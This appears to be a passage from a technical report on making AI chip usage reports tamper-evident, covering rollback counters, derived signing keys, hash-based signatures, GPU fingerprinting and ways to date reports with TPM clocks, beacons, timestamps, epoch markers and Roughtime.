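A report number rises only when the chip signs something, so it doesn't reveal a rollback between two reports. If the chip signs report 14 on Monday and the owner restores the chip's external memory on Sunday night to its state after that report, the next report has the number 15 and the right hash, but a week of computation is missing from the total.

Two counts in the TPM's quote may reveal that the owner restored the AI chip's memory to an earlier state. The reset count rises when the machine starts afresh, and the restart count rises when it resumes from sleep or hibernation. The TPM stores both counts, so restoring the chip's memory doesn't restore them. If the owner shut the server down to rewrite the memory, the next quote will have a higher reset count, even if the chip's own boot count is unchanged.

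A rise in the count is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't proof of cheating, because maintenance raises the count too. The owner may be able to cut power to the AI chip alone while the server keeps running. The owner can also clear the TPM, which returns both counts to zero, but a verifier that stores the previous values will notice the drop. The verifier must also be sure that the quote and the chip's report come from the same machine.

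### Memoir: checking a history from the machine's own TPM

A chip may need to protect more data than its secure memory can hold, such as a detailed log of its work. It usually stores this data on the host's disk, with the counter's current value inside it. When the chip starts, it compares the stored value with the counter and refuses data that is too old. But an ordinary crash can look like an attack. If the power fails after the counter rises but before the new data reaches the disk, every available copy is too old, and the program can never continue. *Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, sets the standard for such systems, which is that after a crash a program must either recover its latest state or stop when it detects tampering.

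Memoir, a system for protected programs on ordinary computers, solves the crash problem with a hash chain of requests. The TPM holds one hash, *H*, and the rest is on the disk:

1. The host saves the current data and the new request to disk.
2. The protected program checks that the data matches *H*, then replaces *H* in the TPM with Hash(*H* ‖ request).
3. It carries out the request and returns the new data for the host to save.

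If the machine crashes before step 3 ends, the host supplies the old data and the same request again. The program computes the hash and compares it with the one in the TPM. If an attacker supplies a different request, the hashes don't match. Repeating the genuine request is harmless because the program always produces the same result from the same inputs.

Parno and colleagues found that protection against rollback added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for the disk write and 33 for the TPM's memory. A second version keeps the running hash in a TPM register and saves it to permanent memory at shutdown. This takes two writes each time the machine starts, so 100,000 writes last 136 years at one start a day. This version needs a backup power supply to give the machine time to save if the main power fails. A stored bit records whether the last save succeeded, so the program rejects its own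 history if an attacker disconnects the backup supply. The same bit would also work with the capacitor in O'Gara and colleagues' design, where a chip could keep the exact count after a successful save and round up after a failed one.

The check takes place inside the owner's machine, and Parno and colleagues assume that the attacker does not mount sophisticated attacks on the hardware. The machine-checked proofs that support their design start from the same assumption, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but risky for an export authority.

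### ROTE and Nimble: letting other machines remember

ROTE, a system from 2017, moves the counter off the device because SGX's own counters performed poorly. Several servers with SGX hold one another's counters in working memory, and a program that restarts retrieves its latest value from the others. The SGX figures in the table above are ROTE's measurements, as cited by Hartono and colleagues. At those rates, continuous use would have worn out a counter in one to three days. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports a somewhat faster average of 60 milliseconds per increment, measured on Windows. A group of four ROTE servers needed 1 to 3 milliseconds, and working memory has no comparable limit on writes.

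The group of servers must keep running because working memory is lost when the power goes off. An owner who runs all the servers can erase the record by switching them off together. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) therefore describes ROTE's protection as less robust than that of counters built into the platform.

Nimble, from 2023, keeps a hash chain for each program instead of a count. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a majority of a group of trusted execution environments must sign each chain's latest state. The program's data can stay in an existing cloud storage service. When the program restarts, it asks the group for the latest hash and checks the data against it. Nimble also has a procedure for replacing members of the group, which ROTE lacks. A long-lived monitoring scheme would need such a procedure because servers fail and inspectorates change their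 equipment. As with any majority scheme, the protection fails if an attacker controls most of the members.

Nimble is safer when it records every update separately, but it is also slower. *Rollbaccine* (2025) presents a rival system and reports that it handles writes 208 times as fast as Nimble does in this mode on a file-system test. Recording updates in batches saves Nimble time but lets an attacker roll back recent updates without detection. The comparison comes from Nimble's competitors, and the test involves far more frequent writes than chip reports would.

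For AI chips, the more useful idea in ROTE and Nimble is to keep the record where the owner cannot reach it. A verifier that stores *L* and the latest hash already does this. If the owner rolls a chip back from report 14 to report 9, its next report is number 10, and the verifier rejects it. The owner can avoid detection only by erasing the record of work that no accepted report has covered yet. That could be up to a week's work at a site that reports weekly, or a year's work at one that reports yearly. The counter inside the chip is therefore most important at sites that report infrequently.

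Later systems mostly keep the same principle but make different practical trade-offs. Hartono and colleagues returned to a hardware counter in 2024 because they judged services such as ROTE too complex for wide adoption. *Confidential Federated Computations*, also from 2024, used a group of machines instead, citing the low speed, weak security and quick exhaustion of hardware counters. Rollbaccine works at the disk level, so the program needs no changes. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) makes authorised rollbacks auditable. Chip monitoring would need something similar for repairs. If a technician replaces a failed memory part and the count restarts from an earlier value, the verifier needs a signed record of who approved the change. Without that record, the verifier's rule against earlier values will lock out a legitimate chip.

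## What does deriving fresh signing keys add?

In every scheme so far, chip 4471 signs all its reports with one permanent key. Its March report therefore still passes the signature check in June, and the verifier needs a nonce or a counter to recognise it as old. If the chip used a different key in each period, the March report would fail June's signature check. A thief who stole one period's key might also be unable to sign for other periods.

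### Many keys from one secret

A key derivation function computes new keys from a secret and some further inputs, which can be public. The same inputs always give the same key, and changing any of them gives an unrelated one. Nobody can work back from a derived key to the secret. A common building block is HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. Chip 4471 could compute

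*K* = HMAC(root secret, chip identity ‖ verifier identity ‖ epoch number)

An epoch is a period that a trusted party identifies by a number or name, which the chip uses in place of clock time. Each input prevents a different kind of misuse:

- The *root secret* stops outsiders from computing *K*, even if they know everything else.
- The *chip identity* stops one chip from answering for another when several keys come from the same secret. M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, describe a server that derives every device's key from one master key and the device's serial number. If each chip has its own root secret, this input is redundant but harmless.
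- The *verifier identity* stops the owner from passing off a report for an inspectorate as one for the regulator. It also means that a key leaked by one authority is useless for deceiving another.
- The *epoch number* makes March's reports fail in June, as long as the verifier accepts only the current key.

The inputs need fixed lengths or separators. Otherwise, chip 447 with verifier 12 and chip 4471 with verifier 2 would both produce the string 44712, and they would get the same key if they shared a root secret.

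The chip can use *K* directly to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that only someone with the same key can produce or check. This is fast, but a verifier that can check the code can also forge it, so a treaty partner could invent a report and accuse the owner of a breach. To avoid this, the chip can use *K* as the seed for a key pair and sign with the private half. *Call for comments* (Silberg, 2026) announced a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that adds options for deriving key pairs. The verifier can't compute the new public key without *K*, so the chip has to send it signed with its permanent key. Anyone who steals the permanent key can then sign false epoch keys.

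An epoch key alone does not prove that a report is fresh. If the chip accepts the epoch number from its host, the owner can advance the number and have the chip sign June's report in March. The chip has to get the epoch number from a source that the owner can neither predict nor imitate.

Deriving a separate key for each verifier and epoch means that old or misdirected reports automatically fail the signature check. Putting the verifier's name and the epoch inside the signed message would also stop these reports, but only if the verifier's software checked those fields. Separate keys also limit what a thief can do with one derived key.

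### DICE ties a key to firmware

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a small part of a device that derives its identity from a hardware secret and the firmware it is about to run. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies it for designers who do not have a TPM available. Each time the device resets, DICE does the following:

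1. It computes the hash of *F*, the first firmware that will run after it.
2. It combines this hash with the unique device secret (UDS) to produce the compound device identifier (CDI): CDI = HMAC(UDS, Hash(*F*)).
3. It blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset.
4. It passes the CDI to the firmware and starts it.

The Trusted Computing Group also permits a plain hash, Hash(UDS ‖ Hash(*F*)), but notes that HMAC protects the secret better.

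The firmware can then derive a key pair from the CDI. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how this process repeats if more firmware follows, with each stage's CDI taking the place of the UDS for the next stage. Each stage also signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and firmware hash, so a verifier can follow the certificates from the hardware to the last program loaded.

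Deriving fresh signing keys protects a usage meter that runs in firmware. If the owner installs a modified version that halves the total, the hash of *F* changes, so the CDI changes too, and the modified firmware cannot sign with the old key.

However, the calculation does not use the date. Chip 4471 computes HMAC(UDS, Hash(*F*)) when it starts on 2 March. If it restarts on 1 June with the same firmware and settings, it gets the same key, so the regulator's signature check will accept March's report in June. DICE provides evidence of which firmware signed a report, but the verifier still needs a nonce, a counter or evidence of time to judge the report's age.

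A firmware update changes the signing key, and the verifier can then reject reports signed with the old one. But the maker could hardly issue an update for every weekly check. If the owner can reinstall the old firmware, doing so also restores the old key, so the verifier has to keep rejecting reports signed with it.

The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers include hardware settings and configuration data in the measurement. If these included a boot count, the key would change at every start. But an AI chip may run for months without restarting, and each new key could need a new certificate.

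Manufacturers may also build a DICE that they can update themselves. Such updates do not normally change the CDI, because DICE does not measure its own code. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer's update process, which a rival state may be unwilling to do.

### A ratchet protects earlier reports

A chip can protect its past reports by hashing its key after each one and erasing the old key. This is a *ratchet*, since anyone can compute the next key from the current one but nobody can go back. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed such a scheme for machines that an attacker might capture, such as electronic wallets. Leaving out the encryption that keeps the log private, the machine records entry *n* with data *D*ₙ in three steps:

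1. It extends a hash chain: *Y*ₙ = Hash(*Y*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *D*ₙ).
2. It authenticates the result: *Z*ₙ = MAC(*A*ₙ, *Y*ₙ).
3. It computes the next key, *A*ₙ₊₁ = Hash(*A*ₙ), and overwrites *A*ₙ.

A trusted machine elsewhere knows the starting key, *A*₀, and can compute every later key to check the log.

Suppose a thief opens the chip after entry 30 and reads *A*₃₁. To forge entry 14, the thief needs *A*₁₄, which the chip has erased. *A*₃₁ is *A*₁₄ hashed 17 times, so recovering *A*₁₄ would mean reversing the hash 17 times, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it even once. Forging the MAC without *A*₁₄ is also infeasible. Earlier entries are therefore safe if the hash and the MAC are sound and the chip erased its old keys.

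Later entries have no such protection. The thief can use *A*₃₁ for entry 31, hash it to get *A*₃₂, and continue exactly as the chip would. Schneier and Kelsey accept this limit because an attacker who has captured the machine can make it write anything.

The difference matters at a site that hands over its reports once a year. Suppose chip 4471 is abroad from 10 April to 25 May and signs reports 15 to 20 there. In November the owner reads the chip's signing key, and in December an inspector comes for the reports. With a permanent key, the owner could rewrite those six reports with coordinates in Singapore, then re-sign all later reports to repair the hash chain. With a ratchet, the owner can delete the six reports but cannot replace them, and the inspector will see the gap.

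The chip must also be unable to recover its starting key, *A*₀. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine encrypts *A*₀ for the trusted machine and keeps no readable copy. If a chip instead derived *A*₀ from a root secret it still held, a thief who read that secret could recompute every past key. Epoch keys of the form HMAC(root secret, epoch) have this weakness even if the chip erases each one after use. The current key must also stay in memory that the owner cannot copy, or the owner could save *A*₁₄ in April and restore it in November.

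Schneier and Kelsey also describe a closing record. The machine writes a final entry and deletes its last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and add a new ending. An AI chip could close its log this way before each inspection, which would reveal whether the owner had withheld the latest reports.

All this assumes that the machine is uncompromised when it writes the log, a condition Kelsey stressed in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). The owner of an AI chip controls the host from the first day, so the ratchet has to run inside the chip.

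Checking the MACs requires the starting key, and a verifier that has it could forge the whole log. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) avoids this problem by using signatures. The private key changes at regular intervals while the public key stays the same, so the verifier can check reports from every period without being able to produce any. Bellare and Miner proved that a thief who obtains the current private key cannot forge signatures from earlier periods. The proof assumes that factoring large numbers is hard and treats the hash function as perfectly random.

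Malkin, Micciancio and Miner (2001) explain in *Composition and Efficiency Tradeoffs for Forward-Secure Digital Signatures* that deriving fresh keys lets the verifier revoke a stolen key without invalidating older signatures. But an owner who has read the key out of its own chip has no reason to report a theft. Until the verifier finds out, the owner can sign false reports for the current period and all later ones.

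### Counter-based one-time codes

Some login tokens combine a secret key with a counter to produce a new code for each login. The algorithm, HOTP, is

HOTP(*K*, *C*) = Truncate(HMAC(*K*, *C*))

where *K* is a key shared with the server and *C* is the counter. Truncation makes the result short enough to type. In M'Raihi and colleagues' worked example, it first gives the number 1,357,872,921, of which the token displays the last six digits, 872921. The server computes the code itself and compares the two. After a match, it moves its counter on, so the same code will not work again except by a rare coincidence.

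The token's counter rises whenever someone requests a code, even if that code never reaches the server. M'Raihi and colleagues therefore let the server try up to *s* consecutive counter values, called the *look-ahead window*. If the server expects 15 and *s* is 10, it can try 15 to 24. If the code for 21 matches, the server accepts it and next expects 22. If the counter had instead reached 30, the server would reject the code and have to resynchronise, perhaps by asking for two or three consecutive codes.

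A larger window tolerates more lost messages but makes guessing easier. With a window of size *s*, the chance of guessing a *d*-digit code in *v* attempts is about *sv*/10ᵈ. For example, five attempts at a six-digit code with a window of 10 have a 50/1,000,000 chance of success, or 0.005 per cent. M'Raihi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of attempts.

AI chips don't need such short codes, since nobody has to type them. A chip can send the full HMAC output and include its readings in the calculation, which plain HOTP does not do. It can also send the counter value openly, so the verifier doesn't have to search for it. The result is a numbered report with a MAC, which the owner can stockpile like any other numbered report.

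### When a rollback breaks the signature itself

An owner who rolls back a chip's counter can get two reports with the same number if the chip uses ordinary signatures. If it uses stateful hash-based signatures, the same rollback can let the owner forge reports that the chip never signed.

Hash-based signature schemes have attracted interest because large quantum computers would break many current signature schemes but probably not hash functions. The private key is a large set of one-time keys, with an index that records which one to use next. A tree of hashes combines the public halves of these keys into one short public key.

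A simplified case shows why each key is safe to use only once. To prepare a one-time key for a one-bit message, the chip chooses two secrets and publishes their hashes. It signs 0 by revealing one secret and 1 by revealing the other. If it signs both, anyone who has seen the two signatures knows both secrets and can sign either bit. Real schemes handle long messages and are more complicated, but Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* that if an attacker obtains signatures on two different messages from one key, forging signatures on arbitrary messages becomes feasible.

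Suppose chip 4471 keeps its index in external memory. It signs a report with one-time key 14, the owner restores the old index, and the chip signs a different report with key 14 again. The owner may be able to forge a report with any location and usage total, without opening the chip.

Cooper and colleagues require the device to save the next index before it releases a signature, just as it must with a report counter. An ordinary "write" command may not be enough, because many operating systems hold data in temporary memory before saving it. If the hardware has a monotonic counter, Cooper and colleagues suggest using its value to choose the one-time key.

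They also forbid devices to export the private key, even in encrypted form. This makes backups difficult, and NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS* describes a planned revision that would allow export with safeguards. The revision was still under way in April 2026, according to the programme entry for *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), an ICMC conference talk. The original ban is better for chip monitoring, because a second device with the same key and its own index would be a clone and would also reuse one-time keys. If a chip breaks, a regulator can replace its registration without recovering the key.

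SLH-DSA, another hash-based scheme, doesn't need the index. In April, NIST (2026) published a draft of versions whose signatures are smaller and faster to check, but which limit each key to 2²⁴ signatures, about 16.8 million. Ten years of hourly reports would use only 87,600 signatures. But an owner who could request 1,000 signatures a second would reach the limit in under five hours, so the chip would still have to count or restrict requests.

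### What a copied root secret gives away

Researchers with physical access to hardware have extracted attestation keys. How much such a theft gives away depends on which secret the thief obtains:

| Stolen secret | Reports the thief can forge |
|---|---|
| One epoch key | Those for that verifier and epoch |
| Current key of a ratchet | Current and later ones |
| A DICE device's CDI | Those from that firmware version |
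| Root secret | Those under every key derived from it, past or future |

The Trusted Computing Group warns that a leaked CDI may allow replay and impersonation, and recommends retiring it, for example with a firmware update. An update does not help if the thief has the UDS, because the thief can hash the new firmware and compute the new CDI just as the chip does. The Trusted Computing Group allows for a provisioning process in which the manufacturer or owner knows the UDS, so some manufacturers may keep copies. Anyone with access to such copies could clone the chip without touching it.

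M'Raihi and colleagues note that if a system derives every device's secret from one master key, a thief who steals that key can rebuild all the secrets from public serial numbers. Giving each chip its own random secret limits the loss to the chip the thief attacked.

Nonces do not detect a clone, and neither do counters if only the clone answers the verifier. The verifier needs a way to recognise the physical chip.

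### Recognising a chip by its hardware

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying AI chips by small differences that arise in manufacturing. They argue that an owner could extract the keys from Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia did not design its security system to withstand advanced physical attacks. A fingerprint would identify the chip without relying on a stored secret.

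The test uses the many processing units that work in parallel inside an AI chip. In each round, one thread in every unit waits for a set delay and then tries to increase a shared counter. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the results of many rounds form the fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait.

Before a chip is sold, the maker or another trusted party runs the test with many random seeds and records the fingerprints. Later, a verifier sends one unused seed, compares the returned fingerprint with the record and measures how long the chip took to reply. The unused seed prevents replay, as a nonce would, and the timing limits how far away the chip can be.

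Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the original record and the other two as later checks, then looked for the closest recorded fingerprint among the 24 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent (98.5 to 100). In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

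The sample is far too small for a national register. If the single-run error rate held for 10,000 chips, a weekly check would misidentify about 120 of them each week, and the rate may be higher with more chips to tell apart. Tee and Happel also have not shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a power cut, a change in temperature or years of use. If it drifted, an honest owner could fail the check.

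They also do not know how well the method resists an attacker. An owner might simulate the chip or run the test faster, for example by overclocking, and use the time saved to answer from farther away. Variation in the running time could also hide the extra time a signal takes to travel a longer distance, and they give no figure for that variation. They developed the test by trial and error because they lacked the details of Nvidia's design, and they call for repeated attempts to break the test.

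The method also needs many recorded seeds because each works only once. Each seed takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds, so recording enough for ten years of weekly checks would take about three hours and 20 minutes per chip. Recording enough for hourly checks would take more than 23 days. The seeds and fingerprints must stay secret, because an owner with a copy of the record could look up the answers.

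A fingerprint cannot replace the signature on a usage report, because it depends on the seed and not on the readings. Using the report's hash as the seed would not solve this, because nobody would have recorded the matching fingerprint before the sale. An owner who had stolen the signing key could therefore let the real chip pass the fingerprint test while using the key to sign a false usage total elsewhere.

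## How can a report be dated without a synchronised clock?

Counters put a chip's reports in order and epoch keys divide them into periods, but neither gives a date. A verifier can date a report with a nonce if it can reach the chip when the report is made. A site that hands over its reports weeks later needs another source of time, most obviously a clock in the chip.

### What a chip's own clock can prove

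A clock counts the ticks of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal. It measures the time since somebody set it, so its date can be no better than that setting. The crystal also runs slightly fast or slow. With an error of at most 50 parts per million, the clock can drift by

86,400 seconds × 0.00005 = 4.3 seconds a day

or about 26 minutes a year. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, an IETF draft on obtaining signed time from servers, give a general rule. If the clock was wrong by at most σ seconds when someone set it, and its rate is wrong by at most φ, then after *d* seconds

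largest error = σ + φ × *d*

Suppose a technician sets the clock of chip 4471 to within 10 seconds on 2 March, and the clock drifts by at most 4.32 seconds a day. By 1 June, 91 days later, its error is at most 10 + 91 × 4.32 = 403 seconds, or just under seven minutes, which is accurate enough for weekly reports.

The rule assumes that the owner does not tamper with the crystal. Heat and cold change a crystal's frequency, and an owner who replaces the crystal with a signal generator can run the clock at half speed.

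A loss of power causes larger errors. A clock without a battery stops when the power goes off, so if a chip spends three days unplugged on a cargo flight, its clock restarts three days slow or with no date at all. Someone then has to set it again. If the host does this, the owner can set the clock ahead to postdate reports, or set it behind to produce missing reports for weeks the chip spent abroad.

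### The TPM's clock and its "safe" flag

The TPM in many servers measures time in two ways. Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)* manual defines `time` as the number of milliseconds since the TPM last powered on, and `clock` as the total time it has been powered since it was last cleared. The TPM can also sign both values on request, using the TPM2_GetTime command (*Class TPMS_TIME_INFO*).

Neither value is a date, but a verifier can work out dates by challenging the TPM twice. Suppose the regulator does so at 09:00 on 2 March and at 09:00 on 9 March. Between the two challenges, the TPM signs a statement for a report without contacting the regulator. The statement's `clock` value is 259,200,000 milliseconds (three days) above the first reading.

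- If `clock` gained seven days between the two challenges, the TPM had power all week. The report dates from 09:00 on 5 March, give or take some drift.
- If `clock` gained only five days, the power was off for two. The report was made at least three days after the first challenge and at least two days before the second, so it dates from between 5 and 7 March.

In the second case, the TPM's reset and restart counts can narrow the range. If both counts in the report match those at the first challenge, the power cut came after the report, and the date is again 5 March.

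The owner can move this clock forward but not back, because the TPM rejects any new value below the current one, as shown in code from the 2014 specification that Linaro hosts. To hide the power cut, the owner could add the two missing days to `clock` afterwards. The verifier could still detect the power cut from `time`, which the TPM sets to zero at every power-on, as the TPM code in Android's repository shows. If `clock` gains more time than has passed on the verifier's own clock, beyond what drift could explain, someone has moved it.

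The "safe" flag shows only whether the TPM's clock might be repeating earlier values. A TPM saves its clock to permanent memory only at intervals. If it last saved the value 1,000,000 and the power fails at 1,003,000, it resumes from 1,000,000 and could sign the same readings again. The Android code therefore sets the flag to "no" when the TPM starts after a shutdown that was not orderly. "Yes" means that the TPM has never reported a higher clock value than the current one, so the verifier can use the readings to put statements in order.

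The flag can be "yes" even when the clock is wrong. If the owner shuts the server down properly, ships it abroad and starts it six weeks later, the clock is six weeks behind and the flag is still "yes". Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest specification, so a verifier should confirm the details for the TPM it is checking.

### What a battery-backed clock would need

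A clock that keeps running without mains power avoids the gaps. The components that O'Gara and colleagues examine for AI chips include real-time clocks and a secure power source. A 220 milliampere-hour coin cell could in theory power a one-microampere clock for 25 years, although the cell itself may not last that long.

Protecting the clock from its owner is harder. The oscillator and the battery connection have to be inside the chip's tamper-resistant package, or the owner can slow the oscillator or disconnect the battery. If the battery fails, the chip must record the failure and leave dates out of its reports until a trusted party sets the clock again. Otherwise the owner could drain the battery and then set the clock from the host.

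The chip also must not rely on its host for the time. A signed message from a time server is not enough, because the owner could hold back a message from 2 March and deliver it on 1 June, leaving the chip's clock three months slow. To prevent this, the chip can send its own nonce to the time server, require the nonce in the signed reply, and reject a reply that takes too long. It can measure the delay by counting its own clock ticks, so it doesn't need to know the date first.

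### Dating a report from outside

A chip with no clock can still produce reports that others can date. One method uses a *random beacon*, a public service that publishes a new unpredictable number at fixed intervals, such as every minute. If the chip includes the number from 09:00 in its report, it must have signed the report after 09:00. This gives the same lower limit on the signing time as a nonce, but the verifier does not have to contact each chip or keep a list of open challenges.

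The beacon's operator might know the numbers in advance and pass them to the owner. To guard against this, the chip can include in its report numbers from two beacons run by parties unlikely to help each other, such as two rival states. If one operator leaks its number early, the other's number still sets the earliest time the report could have been made.

To set an upper limit on the report's date, the owner sends the report's hash to a *timestamping service*, which returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. The usual format is RFC 3161. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) lists its fields, which include the hash, a serial number, the time and, optionally, the accuracy of that time. The service never sees the report, so the owner reveals nothing about the chip's work. But a service that secretly works with the owner could put an old date on a new hash.

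A *public log* makes such backdating easier to detect. The operator builds a Merkle tree from all new entries by hashing each one, hashing the results together in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, so once other parties have stored the root for 1 June, the operator cannot add an entry to that day without changing the root they hold on record. Proving that a report is in a tree of a million entries takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

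### An example with both limits

On the morning of 1 June, the host of chip 4471 gives it the beacon number from 09:00:00. The chip signs a report containing that number, and the host sends the report's hash to a timestamping service. The service's reply gives the time as 09:07:00, accurate to one second. Therefore

09:00:00 < time of signing < 09:07:01

The regulator can check this in December as easily as in June. If the host had not sent the hash until the evening, the range would be wider but still correct.

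If the regulator requires only one of the limits, the owner can exploit it. Suppose the chip has to sign a report every Monday and is abroad from 10 April to 25 May. Six reports are due from that period, for the Mondays from 13 April to 18 May.

If beacon numbers alone date the reports, the owner can save the number from each of the six Mondays. When the chip returns to Singapore on 25 May, the owner has it sign six reports there, one with each saved number. The 13 April number correctly shows that its report was signed after that date, but the chip signed it six weeks later.

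If timestamps are the only evidence of a report's date, the owner can have the chip sign six reports in Singapore on 9 April, then submit the hash of one report for timestamping every Monday. The timestamp for 18 May correctly shows that the last report existed by then, but the report was already more than five weeks old.

If the regulator requires both, the report for 13 April must contain that morning's number and have a timestamp from the same morning. The chip was abroad that whole morning, so it could not have signed anything in Singapore.

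### Epoch identifiers

In the IETF's attestation architecture (Birkholz et al.), a trusted distributor starts each new epoch by sending the same identifier to every participant. The chip includes the latest identifier in its report, and the verifier checks that this identifier is current.

*Epoch Markers* defines formats for these identifiers and calls their distributor the "Epoch Bell". A regulator, a treaty body or a chip maker could run the Bell. Revision 05, dated 3 July 2026, is a working draft, not yet a standard, and expires on 4 January 2027. The numeric codes that would identify most of its formats are only proposals.

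A chip can get the current marker through its host, which can ask the Bell for it, subscribe to updates or listen for a broadcast. In each case the message passes through the owner's equipment, so the chip or the verifier has to check the Bell's signature. If a marker contains only a time or a rising number, the owner can predict its contents, so the report should include the whole signed marker, because nobody without the Bell's key can produce the signature in advance.

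A marker may also contain an RFC 3161 timestamp, which the Bell requests for the hash of the fixed text "EPOCH_BELL" rather than the hash of a report. Including such a marker in a report shows that the chip signed the report *after* the time in the marker, whereas a timestamp on the report's own hash shows that the chip signed it *before* the time given.

Unlike a nonce, one marker can serve any number of chips. A million chips with hourly checks need 24 markers a day instead of 24 million nonces. But each chip can also use the same marker many times, so the owner could obtain several reports in one epoch and submit the most convenient. If each chip numbered its reports in sequence, gaps in the numbers would show that some were missing. Birkholz and colleagues suggest adding a nonce from the verifier where each exchange has to be unique.

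### How the epoch's length sets the replay window

A report remains acceptable until the verifier stops accepting its epoch. Markers take time to arrive, so Birkholz and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept the previous epoch as well as the current one. If the verifier accepts *k* earlier epochs and each lasts *T*, the owner can hold back a report for up to

(*k* + 1) × *T*

With *k* = 1, a chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this much work in the meantime:

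| Epoch length | Longest time a report stays acceptable | Operations a chip could add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 day | 2 days | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

An epoch of a day may do for usage totals but is too long for location.

Very short epochs exclude honest owners on slow connections. If a marker takes six minutes to reach a remote site and the report takes six minutes to come back, the report arrives 12 minutes after the Bell issued the marker. The verifier would reject it with five-minute epochs, where the limit is ten minutes, but accept it with ten-minute epochs.

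For very slow connections, Birkholz and colleagues propose giving each device a list of markers in advance, to use one after another. This works if the device's operator is honest, but a dishonest owner of an AI chip could have it sign a report for every marker on the first day, just as they could with nonces delivered by courier.

An attacker can also interfere with the delivery of markers. If the owner withholds them from the chip, the chip's reports go out of date and the owner gains nothing. But if the owner delays the markers sent to the verifier, the verifier stays in March's epoch and continues to accept March's report. Birkholz and colleagues note in the attestation architecture that a transport protocol can detect missing or reordered markers but not delayed ones. The verifier therefore needs either a connection to the Bell that the owner cannot interfere with or its own clock to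 detect overdue markers.

The dating also depends on the Bell's signing key staying secret. Someone who steals the key can make markers for future epochs, and the owner can then stockpile reports that contain them.

### Roughtime: catching a time server that lies

A chip that gets the time from one server has to trust that server. Roughtime lets a device query several servers and, if their answers conflict, prove the conflict to others. According to Ladd and Dansarie, it is meant to work even for devices that have no estimate of the current time, which suits a chip that has just lost power. By the end of March 2026, the draft specification had reached the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, as an experimental protocol.

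A Roughtime exchange has these steps:

1. The device sends server A a random 32-byte nonce.
2. Server A returns a signed answer, which covers the nonce and contains a time and a radius in seconds. The server guarantees that the true time was within that radius.
3. The device computes the next nonce as Hash(A's answer ‖ new random number) and sends it to server B.
4. It continues in the same way with server C, then goes through all three again in the same order.

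Because B's nonce depends on A's answer, B must have signed after A. The device can therefore compare any two answers. If answer *i* came before answer *j*, then

time*ᵢ* − radius*ᵢ* ≤ time*ⱼ* + radius*ⱼ*

Suppose every radius is three seconds and server C's clock is an hour fast. In the first round, A answers 12:00:00, B answers 12:00:01 and C answers 13:00:02. These answers pass the test because the latest time came last. In the second round, A answers 12:00:03, which means the time is 12:00:06 at the latest. But C signed its answer earlier, in the first round, and that answer means the time was already at least 12:59:59, so one of the two must be wrong.

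The device can send the answers to whoever maintains the list of trusted servers. The answers prove that at least one server gave a false time, and B's agreement with A suggests that it was C. Ladd and Dansarie leave the procedure for removing a server to others. They require at least three working servers run by different parties, because servers that agree on a false time would pass every test. Small errors also pass, since two servers with radii of three seconds can differ by up to six seconds without a conflict.

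The owner can still delay the answers on their way to the chip, so the chip has to reject any that take too long. If the limit is 10 seconds, the chip's clock is wrong by at most 3 + 10 = 13 seconds just after the exchange. A week of drift adds 30 seconds, so a chip that repeats the exchange weekly stays within about 43 seconds of the correct time while it has power.

The same chain could date a report without a clock in the chip. The host obtains a first answer, and the chip includes it in the report. The host then uses the report's hash in place of the random number when it computes the nonce for the second answer. If the first answer gives 09:00:02 and the second 09:00:05, each with a radius of three seconds, the chip signed between 08:59:59 and 09:00:08. The host can do all the communication, because the most it can do is widen this range by delaying a message.

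Such evidence may weaken with age. A Roughtime server signs with a temporary key, and Ladd and Dansarie warn that someone who steals an expired key can still sign false times from when it was valid. A regulator who expects to check dates years later should therefore want responses from several servers. The current version of Roughtime also uses only one signature scheme, Ed25519, which a large quantum computer could break.

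### How the methods compare

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What must be online | Remaining window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock in the chip | The package, the battery and whoever set the clock | Nothing between settings | Error when set, plus 4.3 seconds for each day since |
| TPM clock between two challenges | The TPM and its link to the AI chip | The TPM's host, at both challenges | Drift, plus up to the whole time without power |
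| Beacon and timestamp | That the beacon is unpredictable and the service does not backdate | The host, around the time of signing | Seven minutes in the example |
| Epoch marker | The Bell, its key and the verifier's own supply of markers | Host and verifier, in every epoch with a report | Up to two epochs if the verifier accepts the previous one |
| Roughtime answers around a report | That the servers do not all lie together | The host, around the time of signing | Nine seconds in the example |

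The battery-backed clock and the TPM clock need no messages near the time of signing, but the verifier has to trust hardware that the owner holds. Methods that date a report using an outside service, such as a beacon or a time server, require trust in that service instead. These methods suit rival states better, because each state can run its own service and require every report to include a value from it.

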